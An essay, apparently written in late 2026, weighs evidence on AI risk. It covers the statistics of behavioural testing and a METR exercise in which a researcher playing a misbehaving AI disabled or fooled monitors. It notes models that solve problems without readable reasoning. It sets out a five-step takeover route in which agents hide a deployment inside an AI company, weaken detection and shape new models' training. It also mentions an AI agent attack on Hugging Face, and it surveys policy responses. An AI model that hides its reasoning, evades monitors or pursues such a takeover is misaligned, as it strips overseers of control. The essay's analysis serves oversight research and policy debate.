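A good test would be for a developer to predict how a model will behave in an unfamiliar setting and then check. The test would need many trials. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 realistic trials, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, it could still misbehave almost 1,000 times daily.

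### Would anyone notice?

An AI with harmful goals is much less dangerous if people can see what it is planning. METR's findings on this in early 2026 were fairly reassuring. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitoring software could read it. Deployed monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior, although the systems varied in quality.

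A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had had access to the researcher's notes. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

That advantage has since shrunk. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team is now working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity.

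Developers can measure this change by comparing a model's performance on hard tasks with and without written reasoning. While the gap is large, a model that plans something complicated will probably leave a readable trace. If the gap closes before the new monitors work reliably, METR's reassuring conclusion will no longer apply.

### Does capability become power?

Even an AI with bad goals and a hidden plan needs some way to affect the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take a long time to gain one. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

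On this view, slow adoption limits harm as well as benefit. An AI can't misuse a hospital's records or a power grid's controls if the hospital or grid operator hasn't given it access. Organizations that could do the most damage also tend to have strict rules and much to lose, so they should be among the slowest to hand over control.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the core of this argument while expecting AI capabilities to improve quickly. In medicine, for example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They criticize both the AI executives who expect a century of progress in a few years and the critics who focus on slowing AI down, because both groups tend to ignore such bottlenecks.

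There is also evidence that AI itself still has important limits. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. This result fits the gap between benchmarks and real work. It also fits METR's finding that agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which a takeover would require.

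Kapoor and colleagues would like some bottlenecks removed. For instance, they ask whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing. But a rule that slows down a useful drug may also slow down a dangerous one, so removing bottlenecks can weaken the protection that slow adoption provides. Their answer is to make society more resilient to misuse and accidents. They consider resilience the most neglected defense, and essential because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

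### A takeover that starts inside an AI company

The main reply to the slow-adoption argument is that an AI could begin to take over before most organizations have adopted it. AI companies adopt their own products much faster than anyone else. At Anthropic, for example, the share of research and development work that Claude leads rose steeply during 2026.

A takeover of this kind might go as follows:

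1. Agents start a hidden deployment on the company's own computers.
2. They weaken the systems that could detect them.
3. They influence the training of new models, which then help to hide and expand the deployment.
4. The company hands over more of its work, until the agents control it in practice.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's AI, which gives the agents a way to seize power.

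None of the first four steps requires institutions such as hospitals or armies to adopt AI. METR's findings suggest that AI agents in early 2026 could plausibly have taken the first step on a very small scale, but could not have gotten much further.

The fifth step does depend on the outside world, so slow adoption could delay or prevent it, although it would not delay the beginning of the process. If governments keep AI away from weapons and essential services, agents that controlled an AI company would have fewer ways to take over a country, and people would have more time to find them.

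Hacking is a partial way around slow adoption, because AI agents can attack organizations that never adopted them, as happened to Hugging Face. Slow adoption could even increase the harm if attackers use advanced AI while many organizations defend themselves with older tools.

Repeated assessments like METR's could show which argument the evidence supports. If companies can still find and shut down every unauthorized deployment as AI agents become more capable, the route through an AI company will look less likely. Discovering a deployment that had survived an active search, or that had secretly influenced the training of a new model, would be strong evidence that the route is real. Outside the companies, tracking how many important systems let AI act without a person's approval would be much more informative than tracking the share of businesses that use chatbots.

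### Have people responded in time?

Before the Hugging Face attack, Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about whether frightening but limited failures would lead people to act. The attack is one of the best tests of that question so far. Platformer describes a debate about whether lawmakers should move faster on ways to pace AI development, which followed METR's report. But *AI #179 Part 2* reports that when a reporter at the Capitol asked Altman whether the attack had come up in his meetings, he answered "not really".

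*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) reports that society was mostly not waking up to the danger after the attack. Its author had long expected politicians and the public to crack down on AI companies once the danger became real. The author still expected this after the attack, and thought the attack might be the jolt society needs.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Altman called the letter "very important". He said he would not use the word "deceleration", but he agreed on the need to pace AI and was open to mandatory testing before release.

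Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

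The newsletter Transformer compares three major proposals from members of Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

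The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough to be ready for it.

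| Response | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on the capability trend |
|---|---|---|
| US framework for early government access to models | In force, officially voluntary | Can delay releases |
| Employees' letter | Request to the US government | None directly, but would create tools for slowing progress |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Would slow the use of AI to build better AI |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Little, unless the government blocks a model |
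| MONITOR Act | Not law | Would delay some releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Could limit the growth of capabilities directly |
| Plan A | Recommendation | Would delay superintelligence by ten years |

The framework in the first row comes from a June 2026 executive order, which calls for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department also used an older power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. Lawfare discusses the order and the withdrawal in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). So the US government can act within days, even without a new law.

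### Slowing the curve, or making it less dangerous

Some of these responses would slow the capability trend. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every four months, and each model helps build the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days after each model would stretch the cycle to six or seven months, so three generations would take 18 to 21 months instead of 12. The real delay would probably be shorter, because human researchers and older models could keep working during the wait.

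A law that delays releases, like the MONITOR Act, would protect the public from some misuse, but it would do little to stop a takeover that starts inside a company. It could also make the danger harder to see. METR plots most models by release date, so the public trend could flatten while companies' internal models kept improving at the old pace.

Other responses reduce the danger at each level of capability without changing the trend. They include better alignment training, stronger monitoring, more secure software and most of the resilience measures that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. Their effects would not appear on METR's chart, but there would be fewer serious incidents involving agents of the same ability, or people would catch the incidents sooner.

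To compare the two approaches, suppose that reaching some milestone today would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and that safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year.

| What people do | Years until the milestone | Risk at the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | 8% |
| Delay the milestone by two years | 3 | 5% |
| Double the yearly reduction in risk, with no delay | 1 | 6% |
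| Delay by two years, but stop safety work after the first year | 3 | 8% |

In this example, delay helps only because people use the extra time. Plan A is based on that idea. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it when introducing a podcast episode, the two governments agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both sides comply. People then spend a decade cautiously solving the alignment problem, spreading AI's power widely and keeping the process reversible.

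Plan A would slow AI down much less than its name may suggest. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote from the scenario, which has average real wealth rising about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months. For that growth to happen with the restrictions in force, organizations would still have to adopt AI far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor think likely.

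Another commenter there doubts Plan A's account of the politics. The scenario seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence that the United States and China must manage together. The commenter thinks a government that believed this would be more likely to take over the AI companies, an option the scenario omits, than to leave them in private hands.

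Whether people are responding in time depends on when rules take effect and when AI research is automated. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed it in early December 2026, they would not apply until June 2028, after the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. It would be good evidence that people can respond fast enough if a binding rule took effect before a company automated its research, or if a company held back a profitable model because of its own test results. If AI research is automated while the main measures are still drafts, any protection will have to come from the companies' own actions and existing government powers.
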